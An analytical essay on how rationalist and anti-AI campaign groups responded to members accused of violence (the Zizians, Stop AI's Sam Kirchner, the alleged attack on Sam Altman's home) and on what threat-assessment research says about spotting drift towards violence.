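The alert came after the deaths of Borhanian and the Zajkos, but nearly two years before those of Lind, Maland and Bauckholt. It failed to prevent the later deaths mainly because it warned LessWrong's readers, who were unlikely to include Lind, an elderly landlord, or Maland, a border agent, and Lind already knew he was in danger.

The alert could have helped possible recruits. Snyder and Youngblut may both have become involved after it appeared, since prosecutors have not charged either of them over anything before 2025, but nobody has established when either first took up the group's ideas. Snyder seems to have known LaSota mainly through her blog. A reader who already admires LaSota is unlikely to drop her because her opponents say she is dangerous, particularly when she has already explained on her blog why they would say that.

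How people worded their warnings may have mattered too. LaSota's blog praised the "dark side" and borrowed from the villains of *Star Wars*, and one LessWrong user called it openly evil. Another replied that this was a risky way to warn people, because readers who expected a cartoon villain would find something more thoughtful, decide that the critics had exaggerated, and talk themselves into accepting the rest of the blog's ideas. A third user found the blog so plainly deranged that they wondered why anybody took it seriously. The second user had the best advice, because the people most at risk were those who would read the blog for themselves.

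Keeping the group away from events did roughly what event organisers can expect. None of the deaths took place at a rationalist gathering. But the 2019 protesters had shown that people outside a venue can still block the road to it, and exclusion had no effect on where the group lived or whom it fell out with next. It also had a cost. Several of Brennan's interviewees said that the main sign of someone becoming a Zizian was that they vanished from the internet for a few months, and that the next news of them was that the police wanted them for murder. Once old friends had lost touch, they had no way of noticing anything. (Whether groups should in general expel such people is a harder question than this one case can settle.)

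By 2023 the police and the courts had the most power to act. They held LaSota in custody for months and questioned Zajko about two murders, yet three more people died. Expecting a web forum to have done better would be unfair, because rationalists could not search a house, hold a suspect or guard a witness.

The rationalist community could have done more before the end of 2022, while members of the group still had friends in it. A careful rebuttal of LaSota's decision theory would probably have helped most, if someone her readers respected had written it and published it where a search for her name would find it. Friends could have offered a room to anyone who wanted to leave, since people with nowhere else to live find leaving hardest. They could also have kept records of threats and given them to the police, though the false report of a gun in 2019 showed why this needed caution. In a LessWrong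 discussion of the case, one user asked how functional the community could be if it didn't push back against people like Ziz. Someone replied that the need to do something doesn't justify doing just anything. Insulting LaSota or her beliefs about animals, as one commenter had just done, didn't make anyone safer.

### Why the scene produces such groups

Brennan looks for causes by comparing the Zizians with two groups that did a great deal of harm without killing anyone. Leverage Research studied psychology, and its factions ended up fighting each other with occult rituals. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose members adopted their leader's cynical theory of human motives.

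In Brennan's view, the trouble starts with the apparent promise in *The Sequences* that people can learn to think so well that they solve their own problems and join the small elite who will decide humanity's future. Newcomers who believe this find a community of ordinary people instead. Some keep looking for an authority who will deliver what they were promised, and those with the worst problems look hardest. Many members of the harmful groups were mentally ill, traumatised, out of work or barely able to pay the rent. Transgender people were especially likely to be members, because families often cut them off and a tight-knit group could feel like a refuge.

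Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the beliefs themselves had done the damage, whereas academics who study cults often treat beliefs as an excuse for control by a leader. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, meaning that they act on everything that follows from a belief, and who are willing to break ordinary rules to reach a goal. Doing both is dangerous if the belief is wrong. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew members of both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that some people reject the usual experts and then find that they can't reason well enough alone. "They do outsource their thinking to others," Taylor said, "but not to the typical authorities."

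Believing that AI will soon cause extinction puts people under more pressure. Those who lack the skills to help prevent it may attach themselves to any group that claims to be helping, and may also spend years trying to repair their own minds so that they can be of use. Brennan found that the worst groups held tense conversations about one another's psychology for up to ten hours at a time, while groups with practical tasks did much better. Mike Blume arrived at Benton House, the first rationalist group house, depressed, unemployed and believing that the future of the universe depended on him getting out of bed. He learned to program, and now works as a programmer and gives to charity. He had the same fears as people who came to harm elsewhere and was similarly vulnerable, so fear and vulnerability can't fully explain the harm.

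Isolation also contributed. Leverage's researchers lived, worked and dated within the organisation, and some found it hard to manage once they left. People in the wider scene unintentionally made the isolation worse, because members of a group with a bad name had to defend it at every party and eventually stopped going. Brennan therefore advises people with a friend in such a group to keep up ordinary conversation, without attacking the group or making the friend justify it. Brennan also wants newcomers to be told honestly how few of them will ever get a job in AI safety, and reassured that their lives aren't pointless without one.

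This analysis is persuasive about Leverage and Black Lotus, whose former members could describe what had happened to them, but it is weaker on the Zizians. One interviewee doubted that the Zizians fit the pattern of inward-looking houses at all, and Brennan only "kind of" disagreed.

### Whose violence was it?

Critics of the rationalists can point out that the Zizians met through the community's workshops, houses and online discussions, and that prominent rationalists invented the theory the group misread. They can add that the community taught people to distrust conventional judgement and act on long chains of reasoning, but had little help to offer those who reasoned badly.

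The opposite view is that the community is being blamed for the acts of a few people who despised it. The Zizians' first known confrontation was with CFAR itself. Zajko has written from jail that members of the Bay Area technology world are trying to discredit her and her friends, which suggests that she doesn't see them as her own side. One of Brennan's interviewees also doubted that rationalists are more dysfunctional than other people. Murder isn't rare, but people pay more attention to it when the killers have an unusual philosophy.

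A rough calculation gives that doubt some support. The United States has about five murders a year for every 100,000 people, so a scene of 10,000 people would commit about five in a decade at that rate. Prosecutors attribute four to the Zizians. But the 10,000 is a guess, and educated people in office jobs commit far fewer murders than average, so four is probably still high for a scene like this one. These killings are also unusual because the accused shared a doctrine as well as knowing each other.

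Both readings can be partly right. The community didn't want this violence or gain from it, and the people accused saw the community as an enemy. But they took one of its ideas when they left, and rationalists are better placed than the police to explain what is wrong with that idea to future readers of LaSota's blog.

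## What did Stop AI do when its co-founder gave up nonviolence?

Stop AI's members were much better placed to notice trouble than the rationalists who worried about the Zizians, because they worked closely with Sam Kirchner and several had shared a house with him. After he allegedly turned violent in November 2025, they refused him money, expelled him, and warned the police and the AI companies, all within a week. They also lost track of him, and the most recent reports, from July 2026, still describe him as missing. No court has ruled on the alleged assault or threats. Most of what is known about that week comes from colleagues he had fallen out with.

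### The split from PauseAI

Kirchner, a former electrical technician from Seattle, organised protests under the name "No AGI" before Stop AI existed. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Through PauseAI he met Guido Reichstadter, a jeweller who had once spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. PauseAI US says the two men split from the group because its leaders wouldn't let them chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and block people's way out.

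The Atlantic reported in December 2025 that Stop AI's founders had found PauseAI too genteel. They turned to Gene Sharp's 1973 book *The Methods of Nonviolent Action*, whose tactics include sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment".

Elmore objected to lawbreaking, so her decision to expel the two men is not evidence that she foresaw violence. The expulsion did protect PauseAI US, which could truthfully say in November 2025 that it had never worked with Stop AI. The new group was so small that a quarrel with a founder involved nearly everyone. It had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, according to figures from The Register cited in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

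### Sunday 16 November: the demand for money

On 28 October, members had elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. Hall thought people shut down when campaigners frightened them too much, and wanted a more hopeful message, but Kirchner preferred the gloomy one. At a planning meeting on 16 November, Kirchner argued with the others about the wording for a demonstration, then walked out, saying he would go ahead with his idea alone.

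Hall told The Atlantic that Kirchner demanded access to the group's funds that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Hall went to hospital, where staff checked him for concussion, and he showed the magazine his discharge form. The form is evidence of the hospital visit, but not of who hit him. The Atlantic could not reach Kirchner.

Hall knew only that an angry colleague wanted money, and he worried about what Kirchner might spend it on. Refusing was probably the best decision anyone made that week. If Hall was wrong to refuse, he could hand over the money the next day, but if he was wrong to hand it over, he might never get it back. But the decision seems to have been his alone, which put him in danger. If payments had needed two people's approval, Kirchner would have had less to gain from confronting one of them.

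### Monday to Thursday: keeping it private

Hall says that on Monday morning Kirchner was apologetic but exasperated by how slowly the movement was going. Hall recalls him saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Hall and Kaufmyn say that members then called the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what Kirchner might do, and that nothing came of the call.

By then the group knew that Kirchner had allegedly attacked a colleague, had rejected its central principle, and believed OpenAI's work could kill his family. But he had accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done, and his colleagues didn't think he had a weapon or the means to get one. They decided that he could no longer be part of Stop AI, though they stayed in contact with him until Thursday evening. They did not yet warn the AI companies.

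Waiting was defensible while they could still reach him. As far as they knew, he had threatened nobody, and a warning would have put him on several companies' security lists and might have ended their conversations with him. But they could have reported the punches to the police, who would then have had an alleged crime to investigate rather than a worry about what he might do. Someone he trusted could have offered to stay with him or go with him to a doctor. Kaufmyn later told the writer Morgan (2026) that she could tell he was "really depressed" and had wanted to help, but that he was always guarded. The group could also have agreed on Monday to warn the companies as soon as he stopped answering.

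### Friday 21 November: the empty flat

Just before 4 a.m. on Friday, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He was due in court that morning with Kaufmyn and Reichstadter over the blockades of OpenAI. The group had invited reporters to hear all three speak on the courthouse steps at 8 a.m., and its press release quoted Kirchner on his "legal and moral obligation" to stop the company. He missed the hearing, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest (KQED, *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*).

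Members went to his flat in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. He had left his laptop and phone, but his bicycle and camping gear were gone. Kaufmyn suspected that he was camping, but he might also have been planning an attack or been in danger of harming himself. Since the group could no longer ask him what he intended, it called the police again and alerted security staff at the major AI companies. Without the court date, his colleagues might not have checked the flat for days.

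Just before 11 a.m., San Francisco police received a 911 call about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*. OpenAI told its staff to stay inside and sent them three pictures of the man. It also asked them to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of its security team told them there was no sign of "active threat activity".

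No attack followed, though this doesn't prove that the warning prevented one, since Kirchner may never have meant to go there. The warning reached the people at possible risk within hours. It also frightened them that afternoon, but sending it still seems reasonable, because the only people who knew Kirchner well could not say where he was.

Stop AI named him publicly the next day. Doing so risked damaging his reputation for life and making him less willing to come home, but police radio had already broadcast his name, and a public statement could reach potential targets the group hadn't thought to call. City Journal, in an article critical of the movement's rhetoric, credited Stop AI for publicising the disappearance and alerting the police.

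The wording of the statement was less successful. At the end, the group told Kirchner that it cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he hadn't "crossed a line you can't come back from". It then added the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." An EA Forum commenter found the slogan inappropriate when hundreds of people were afraid that Kirchner might hurt them, and said that his time working on AI had to be over. It makes sense to tell a missing man that he can still come back, because someone who believes his life is ruined has less reason to avoid violence. But the group could have said that without promising victory or suggesting that he might return to campaigning.

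### Where the accounts conflict

Nobody in Stop AI has seen Kirchner since, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Several disagreements are hard to resolve without his account.

| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Did Kirchner threaten anyone? | Callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people" (Goldman); police radio said that he might have bought weapons (WIRED) | Stop AI said that it knew of no specific threat and had not believed he had a weapon |
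| What led to the alleged assault? | Hall refused to give him access to funds (Stop AI, The Atlantic) | The victim had stopped him from trying to buy weapons (Transformer) |
| How did Kirchner leave Stop AI? | The group expelled him | He announced that he was no longer part of it |
| How did Reichstadter leave? | The group removed him in 2025 (Stop AI, quoted by Goldman) | He left in August 2025 amid internal disputes (Morgan); KQED still called him a member that December, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated in 2026 |

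The disagreement about threats is the most serious. The Atlantic says that Kirchner's colleagues made a series of 911 calls, so some of the callers may have belonged to Stop AI. If they did, perhaps one of them had heard something that the group's statement left out. Or a warning that he might get a weapon may have become a report that he had one as it passed from caller to dispatcher to police radio. Nobody has confirmed either explanation. A company might lock its doors in either case, but whether Kirchner made threats matters a great deal for him legally, because threatening to kill people is a crime and frightening friends usually isn't.

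Transformer's account of the assault probably merges two parts of the group's statement, the refusal of money and the fear that he would buy a weapon. It makes him sound much closer to an attack than the statement does.

Reichstadter may have resigned under pressure, which could be described as either leaving or being removed. Stop AI made its claim to have removed both founders only days after the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, when it had an obvious reason to stress its distance from them. Mentioning the two men together was also a little unfair to Reichstadter, because only Kirchner is accused of assault.

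### Why didn't anyone see it coming?

Stop AI had a strict rule against violence, and Kirchner had publicly committed himself to nonviolence many times. Friends told The Atlantic that they had believed him. He may well have been sincere, but a promise only shows what someone intends when he makes it, and Kirchner was under increasing strain. Stop AI also gave a practical reason for the rule on its website, saying that nonviolent movements "can meet their goals quickly" if enough people cooperate. That reason is risky to give an impatient person because it becomes less convincing every month the movement fails. Hall's account of Monday's conversation fits this, although nobody else knows what Kirchner was thinking.

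Some of his earlier remarks look worrying in hindsight. In a podcast in October 2024, he said he was willing to die for the cause, and that a criminal record didn't matter if everyone would soon be dead. A Stop AI press release quoted him as saying that life would not be worth living if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs. He often spoke of his fear that AI would kill his sister. His friends thought he could be hot-headed, and one of them, Sorgen, who had become deeply depressed as a young campaigner against nuclear weapons, sometimes urged him to tone it down and take a breath.

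But these remarks would not have singled him out, even within Stop AI. Techdirt also quotes a September 2024 post in which Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AI developers with precautions proportionate to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". This was much more violent than anything in Kirchner's podcast, and Stop AI said that it didn't permit even jokes about violence. Anyone judging the two founders only by their words could easily have worried more about Reichstadter, but he went on to stage a nonviolent protest, a 30-day hunger strike.

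The rule became more useful after Kirchner allegedly broke it, because his colleagues didn't have to argue about whether a founder could stay after hitting someone and renouncing nonviolence. This probably helped the group's leader, who had been in the job for less than three weeks.

### Stop AI after Kirchner

Hall spent at least two and a half weeks searching the Bay Area's hills and alleys for Kirchner, afraid that he would hurt himself or someone else, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. In early December, San Francisco police warned that Kirchner could be armed and dangerous. Members told SFGATE that his absence had also lost them a subpoena that would have required Altman to testify at their trial. They may be wrong, because KQED reported that the judge at the hearing he missed had left the decision on the subpoena to whoever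 presided over the trial, and a court threw it out in December.

John Sherman, the podcast host who had interviewed Kirchner in 2024, publicly begged him not to do anything violent. Sherman also took down that episode and a documentary he had made with Stop AI, though the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt had kept copies. He may not have wanted to spread Kirchner's words, but deleting the recordings made it harder for other groups to learn from what Kirchner had said.

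Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, wrote that he felt responsible for not realising that Kirchner could "act out to this extent". He said that he and the organisers had pushed back on some matters. Ellen described what had happened as a mental health crisis and asked campaigners to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027, though whether such predictions contributed is disputed. His regret is to his credit, but people who saw far more of Kirchner also didn't foresee what happened that week.

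The group continued to change its message, as Hall had wanted before the quarrel. On the morning Kirchner vanished, Kaufmyn still told reporters that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. By February 2026, she was telling Morgan that members didn't want "the message to be all doom". They now talked about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses as well as extinction. Hall hoped to help organise a global general strike. Stop AI's last public event of 2025 was a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, where members prayed for the lives of everyone, including people who work at AI companies.

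Stop AI also handed control to a leadership council, and members of Extinction Rebellion began to mentor the group in "regenerative culture", the practice of building healthy relationships through mutual care. These are sensible responses to what went wrong. Joint leaders can refuse a demand together, and a guarded member may find it easier to admit to despair in a group that regularly asks how people are feeling. But the new, softer message may drive away the members most frightened of extinction. Hall thinks that Kirchner felt "betrayed and scared" when others in the group resisted the gloomier one.

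In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal profiled Kirchner. In a Hebrew summary for ynet, Kahan (2026) discusses his disappearance alongside the attack on Altman's home and a shooting at the house of an Indianapolis councillor, where someone left a note opposing data centres, but gives no evidence that the three cases are connected. The headline says that activists are preparing for war, which is a strange description of Stop AI, since the group had spent the winter holding a vigil and learning to look after its members.

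At a press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and spoke directly to Kirchner after a reporter asked about him. She asked him to get in touch, and said that the group was worried about him and that they could all learn from their mistakes.

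## What could the forums have known about the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home?

Nobody who runs PauseAI or Stop AI appears to have met Daniel Moreno-Gama, the young Texan whom prosecutors accuse of attacking Altman's home on 10 April 2026. Their moderators knew him only through his username and some short messages. Kirchner's colleagues knew much more about him because they had shared a house, and some could tell that he was depressed.

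### The attack and the court case

Prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to kill Altman and threw an incendiary device at his home, which set fire to an outside gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in, and said that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested him there. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes a document that he was allegedly carrying. Its first part, "Your Last Warning", had his name on it and advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. It also listed names and addresses and included an appeal for others to join him. He had allegedly emailed a version to his former college the same day.

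He faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and two federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to Newsday (2026), and he pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May. A week later Judge Kenneth Wine refused to release him. Wine accepted that the defendant might be seriously mentally ill but said the court had to protect the public, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

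The lawyers disagree about his state of mind. Diamond Ward, his public defender, says he was suffering from acute psychosis. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental health problems and that he understood what he believed his mission to be, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Her claim about his mental health was weakened on 8 July, when a court heard that he has a diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. But the diagnosis doesn't settle what he intended in April. Ward's office told reporters it was not seeking diversion for the time being.

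ABC7 San Francisco reported that, at the July hearing, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justified a trial. The outcome of that hearing is unclear, and the accused man is presumed innocent unless convicted.

Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the article reports no connection between the woman and any AI group.

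Two days after the first attack, there was gunfire at the same property. The authorities said that hatred of AI had motivated the first attack, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but they don't appear to have said so about the second. Dee, in *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists*, attributes the shots to two people aged 23 and 25, and reports that OpenAI called the incident unrelated to Altman. Dee suspects that a company might say this after two attacks in one weekend whether or not it was true. That is possible, but the shooting has no known link to Moreno-Gama or the AI safety community, so counting it as a second attack by AI's opponents is a guess.

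### 34 messages in two years

According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), Moreno-Gama joined its Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, roughly one every three weeks. He attended no events and took part in no campaigns. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI didn't identify that message or give its date. PauseAI has an interest in how the messages look, but misdescribing them would have been foolish because investigators might read them.

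On 3 December 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI had told its staff to stay indoors because of Kirchner, he posted his best-known message: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator reading it then would have seen something almost any campaigner might write, though it sounds like an announcement to anyone who knows about the attack. PauseAI exists to get people to act, and midnight is a common image for approaching disaster. Goldman mentions a 2024 documentary about the movement, featuring Elmore, called *Near Midnight in Suicide City*.

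eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes other posts, including one that called AI's trajectory "a race to the grave". These are bleak, but they describe what AI might do to people and say nothing about what anyone should do to AI companies. eWeek also found that his tone hardened over time. A moderator could have noticed this only by reading two years of occasional messages together, and would have had little reason to do so before the warning. His username, "Butlerian Jihadist", refers to a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In a group that opposes advanced AI, that would look like a joke.

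Some of the most alarming facts about the case may not have existed in December or January. A prosecutor told Wine that Moreno-Gama had planned the attack for weeks. If that is right and it was only weeks, there was no plan to discover in those months. Ward described him as an ordinary community college student with a job at a pizzeria until his mental health declined, and said he began seeing a psychiatrist in February.

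Duffy reported in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that the accused man was still posting on PauseAI's server in the weeks before the attack, so its moderators had the best chance of noticing a change. Their earlier warning suggests that they were paying attention. But moderators who give a warning only tell people what they mustn't write, and somebody would have had to ask him to find out what he was thinking.

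### The question on Stop AI's forum

Moreno-Gama also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Moderators gave him a firm yes, and he stopped using the forum. Stop AI says this happened several months before the attack. He must have asked by January 2026, because the question led journalists to interview him that month. Kirchner had allegedly renounced nonviolence only in November, so Stop AI's moderators had more reason than most to take an interest in such a question.

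Plenty of harmless people might ask the same thing. A newcomer might want to discuss Kirchner or whether a treaty should allow airstrikes, or to check that the group was nonviolent before joining. A troll might be hoping for an embarrassing answer. If PauseAI had already given Moreno-Gama his warning, he could just have been trying to avoid another. From the question alone, a moderator could reasonably infer that he had something to say about violence and suspected the group wouldn't like it. That was a good reason to be curious about him, but not to call the police. His question was nowhere near the kind of post that Habryka, in *There should be a discussion about LW's policy to allow*, said he would report.

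The moderators applied their rule correctly, and it had the effect they wanted. Nobody on the forum had to read a case for violence, and anyone who might have agreed with him had nothing to reply to. After the attack, Stop AI could truthfully say that it had refused to host such talk. But their answer ended the conversation before anyone learned why he was asking. His silence afterward wouldn't have seemed odd, since many people who join a forum post once or twice and never come back.

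Reporters at Longview, which makes the podcast *The Last Invention*, saw the question, and one of them privately messaged him to ask him to elaborate. He answered that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. He might have been making a tasteless joke, and he named no target or date, but no moderator could reasonably have ignored that answer.

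He was more guarded when Longview's editor, Andy Mills, interviewed him remotely in late January. Mills asked whether people should prevent extinction by whatever means necessary, and after a long pause he said, "no comment". When Mills asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person wouldn't make much of a dent. That was a practical objection, which he could have dropped without changing his mind about right and wrong. He also said he disagreed with what Mangione did, but found it interesting that many people had been able to excuse it.

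Mills published an account of the interview, *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), within a week of the attack. In Longview's version, Mills admits the remark about Mangione stands out now in a way it didn't in January, and remembers the accused man as earnest and cogent. If an experienced journalist could talk to him at length and miss the significance of what he said, a volunteer moderator might well have missed it too. Longview's account doesn't mention any warning to Altman, OpenAI or the police, though someone may have given one.

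### What a follow-up would have involved

Stop AI's moderators could have kept their rule and also messaged the man privately to say that the forum didn't allow talk of violence, but that they would like to know why he had asked and how he was. If he had then mentioned killing executives, a moderator could have saved the exchange, shown it to a colleague, and asked the man what he meant and whether he had anyone to talk to.

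They could also have asked PauseAI whether it knew him. He called himself "Butlerian Jihad" on Stop AI's forum, so PauseAI's moderators would have found him easily. Together, the two groups would then have had what neither had in full: his question, his explanation of it, and an ambiguous message he had already been warned about. Only reporters are known to have seen his remark about tech executives, and they had no responsibility for either forum.

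He might not have confided in a moderator. A journalist was offering him an audience, while a moderator had just threatened to ban him. He might have ignored the message or given careful answers like those he later gave Mills.

Following up would mainly take volunteers' time. If one in 200 people who ask such a question is dangerous, and each follow-up takes half an hour, volunteers would spend 100 hours for every dangerous person they contacted. These numbers are invented, but a busy group might not bother if the real ones were similar. If the forum got one such question a month, the work would take only six hours a year, but volunteers would contact a dangerous person only about once in 17 years on average. Moderators would probably stop taking the task seriously long before then.

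Some of the harmless people would feel accused, and a few would leave. Moderators are rarely trained to judge whether someone is dangerous, and a clumsy message could upset a person who was already unwell. The group would also risk its reputation. If a man later faced charges of attempted murder, screenshots of a Stop AI organiser privately discussing violence with him would look terrible, even if everything the organiser said was sensible. And if the moderators heard something worrying and did nothing, people would blame them far more than if they had never asked, which gives a group a selfish reason not to find out. Adding a second moderator to the conversation and keeping a full record would reduce both risks.

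Nobody knows whether a follow-up would have changed anything. Moreno-Gama stayed on PauseAI's server after he left Stop AI's forum, so contact with a campaign group clearly wasn't enough by itself. But so soon after Kirchner's disappearance, Stop AI should have been willing to spend just half an hour for the chance of hearing what he told a reporter.

### What the groups said and changed afterwards

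PauseAI condemned the attack, wished Altman and his family safety, and banned Moreno-Gama from its server. The ban came too late to protect anyone and nearly destroyed evidence. A moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI normally does after a ban, and stopped only when the group realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI deserves credit for disclosing this. It could avoid the problem in future by saving a banned user's messages before deleting them.

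PauseAI said, correctly, that no organisation can predict or control everyone who joins a public server. It also argued that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. That may be right in general, but it fits this case badly. Moreno-Gama had been on the server for two years without attending an event or joining a campaign, so he had received very little of the companionship PauseAI had in mind. Members can urge restraint on someone they know, but a person can read and post on an open server for years without anyone getting to know him.

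Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when journalists began asking about the attack. She told Goldman that people were smearing PauseAI US. Moreno-Gama had posted on the international server, which is separate from the channels her group uses to organise, and had taken no further steps towards volunteering. This distinction is accurate and matters for deciding who was responsible for him. It also shows that even careful vetting can't screen people who never volunteer.

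In a post on X on 14 April, Stop AI described the exchange on its forum and said its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence. It presented the firm yes as evidence in its favour, and didn't discuss whether anyone should have asked him more.

Many other people in the AI safety community denounced the attack, and Yudkowsky wrote his essay arguing that only law could prevent extinction. *You can't trust violence* describes "a chorus" of such statements on social media. OpenAI said there was no place for violence against anyone, whatever their laboratory or side of the debate. Elsewhere online, Duffy found several people calling the attack justified, and one who called Moreno-Gama and Mangione heroes. Duffy's report doesn't connect these people with the campaign groups, but a document asking others to join in might reach people like them.

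Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told Duffy that the group would "double down" on peaceful, lawful advocacy. He worried that "much darker movements" could start to grow. In its later essay on respectful dialogue, PauseAI promised to act in good faith and treat everyone with respect. In these statements, neither PauseAI nor Stop AI announced new checks on who could join or new steps for moderators to take when someone raised violence. Moderators may have changed their practice without saying so. If they haven't, Stop AI will give the next newcomer who asks the same question the same answer, again without asking why they want to know.

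## Can a community see drift towards violence early?

If a moderator asks a newcomer why they want to talk about violence, somebody has to judge the answer. Police officers and psychologists call this work threat assessment. It means judging from a person's behaviour whether they pose a danger, and managing the case to reduce that danger. Most of the research is about assassins and lone terrorists, and it is more encouraging about friends' ability to notice warning signs than about the use of checklists to predict violence.

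### Behaviour rather than beliefs

Profiling means looking for people who fit a description of the typical attacker, such as a lonely young man with extreme opinions. Threat assessment instead starts with something a person has done. In 1999 Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil published a study for the US Secret Service of 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, public figures in the United States since 1949. No single profile fitted them. Few had sent a threat to the person they meant to harm, so Fein and Vossekuil advised investigators to consider whether someone poses a threat, not only whether they have made one.

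*From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*, a case study of a shooting at Aarhus University in Denmark, helps explain why profiles are poor at predicting violence. The gunman had several grievances, a deprived background, a long history of rejection, violent fantasies and signs of depression. Researchers often find these factors in lone attackers, but many different combinations can lead to the same act, and plenty of people have all of them and hurt nobody.

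A profile based on beliefs would be useless in the AI safety community, because a list of everyone who puts the risk of extinction above 10% would include researchers at the AI companies.

Assessors look instead for leakage, which means telling others of an intention to do harm. They also look for fixation on a target, preparation, and a sudden break with friends or routine. Tom, the invented volunteer who hands out leaflets for Marta's chapter, might tell her that AI will kill everyone by 2028. Half the chapter may share that belief. If he stops turning up on Saturdays, drops his friends and keeps bringing up one executive's name, Marta has seen his behaviour change. If he then mentions that he has worked out where the executive lives, she has a reason to act that depends little on what he believes about 2028.

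### How often somebody knew

Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists from the United States and Europe in *Bombing Alone* (2014). In 64% of cases, the person had told friends or relatives that they intended to engage in terrorism. Other people knew about the person's extreme ideology in 79% of cases, and about the grievance behind it in 82%.

The FBI's *Lone Offender* (2019) covers 52 men who carried out attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. Of these men, 96% had produced writings or videos for other people to see. The FBI concluded that relatives, friends, online contacts or strangers had usually been in a position to notice something worrying.

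Both studies rely on what investigators and reporters found afterwards. A friend may remember a vague remark as a clear warning after the violence, and another who knew beforehand may never admit it. So the 64% could be too high or too low.

The share of attackers who told somebody is also easy to misread. A friend who has just heard an alarming remark needs to know what share of the people who say such things go on to attack, and a study that contains only attackers can't supply that number. *The Base Rate Study* (2020) partly fills the gap by asking 2,108 members of the general public about the supposed risk factors and comparing their answers with data on lone-actor terrorists. The terrorists were more likely to have a criminal conviction, a history of substance abuse, military experience, a diagnosed mental disorder or no job. But millions of law-abiding people have at least one of these,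 so the differences are of very little use in judging any individual.

### The TRAP-18 list

Many professionals work from a list of signs called the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18. Guldimann and Meloy (2020) describe it in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*. Ten of its 18 items are background characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a thwarted career, which may justify keeping an eye on someone. The other eight are warning behaviours, which suggest that an attack may be close. The list doesn't depend on any ideology, so an assessor could use it for someone who fears AI as readily as for a neo-Nazi. It is based on the assumption that such attacks are planned rather than impulsive, which gives other people time to notice.

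| Warning behaviour | What it means | What might look similar in a harmless campaigner |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Looking up a company's address for a march |
| Fixation | A preoccupation that crowds out work and friends | Leaving a job to campaign full time |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a soldier, or admiring past attackers | Taking a warlike username from a novel |
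| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from any planned attack | Getting into a scuffle at a blockade |
| Energy burst | A rush of activity connected with the target | The week before a demonstration |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intention to do harm | A tasteless joke in a group chat |
| Last resort | Believing that time has run out and only violence is left | Saying that time is running out |
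| Direct threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand | A badly worded placard |

An untrained volunteer using this table could find half of the signs in any committed organiser. The differences between that organiser and someone drifting towards violence are in the details and context, which an assessor has to ask questions to learn.

Nobody has shown that the TRAP-18 can predict who will attack. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a systematic review from December 2025, found six relevant studies. In all of them, the researchers already knew what the people they studied had gone on to do. One study compared terrorists who had carried out an attack with terrorists whose attacks were thwarted. Five items differed significantly between the groups, but two of the five were more common in the thwarted group. That may only mean that people who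 show more warning signs are easier to catch, in which case the study measured how visible the plotters were, not how dangerous. Another study compared attackers with people who had not attacked, and found seven items more common in the attackers and two more common in the others.

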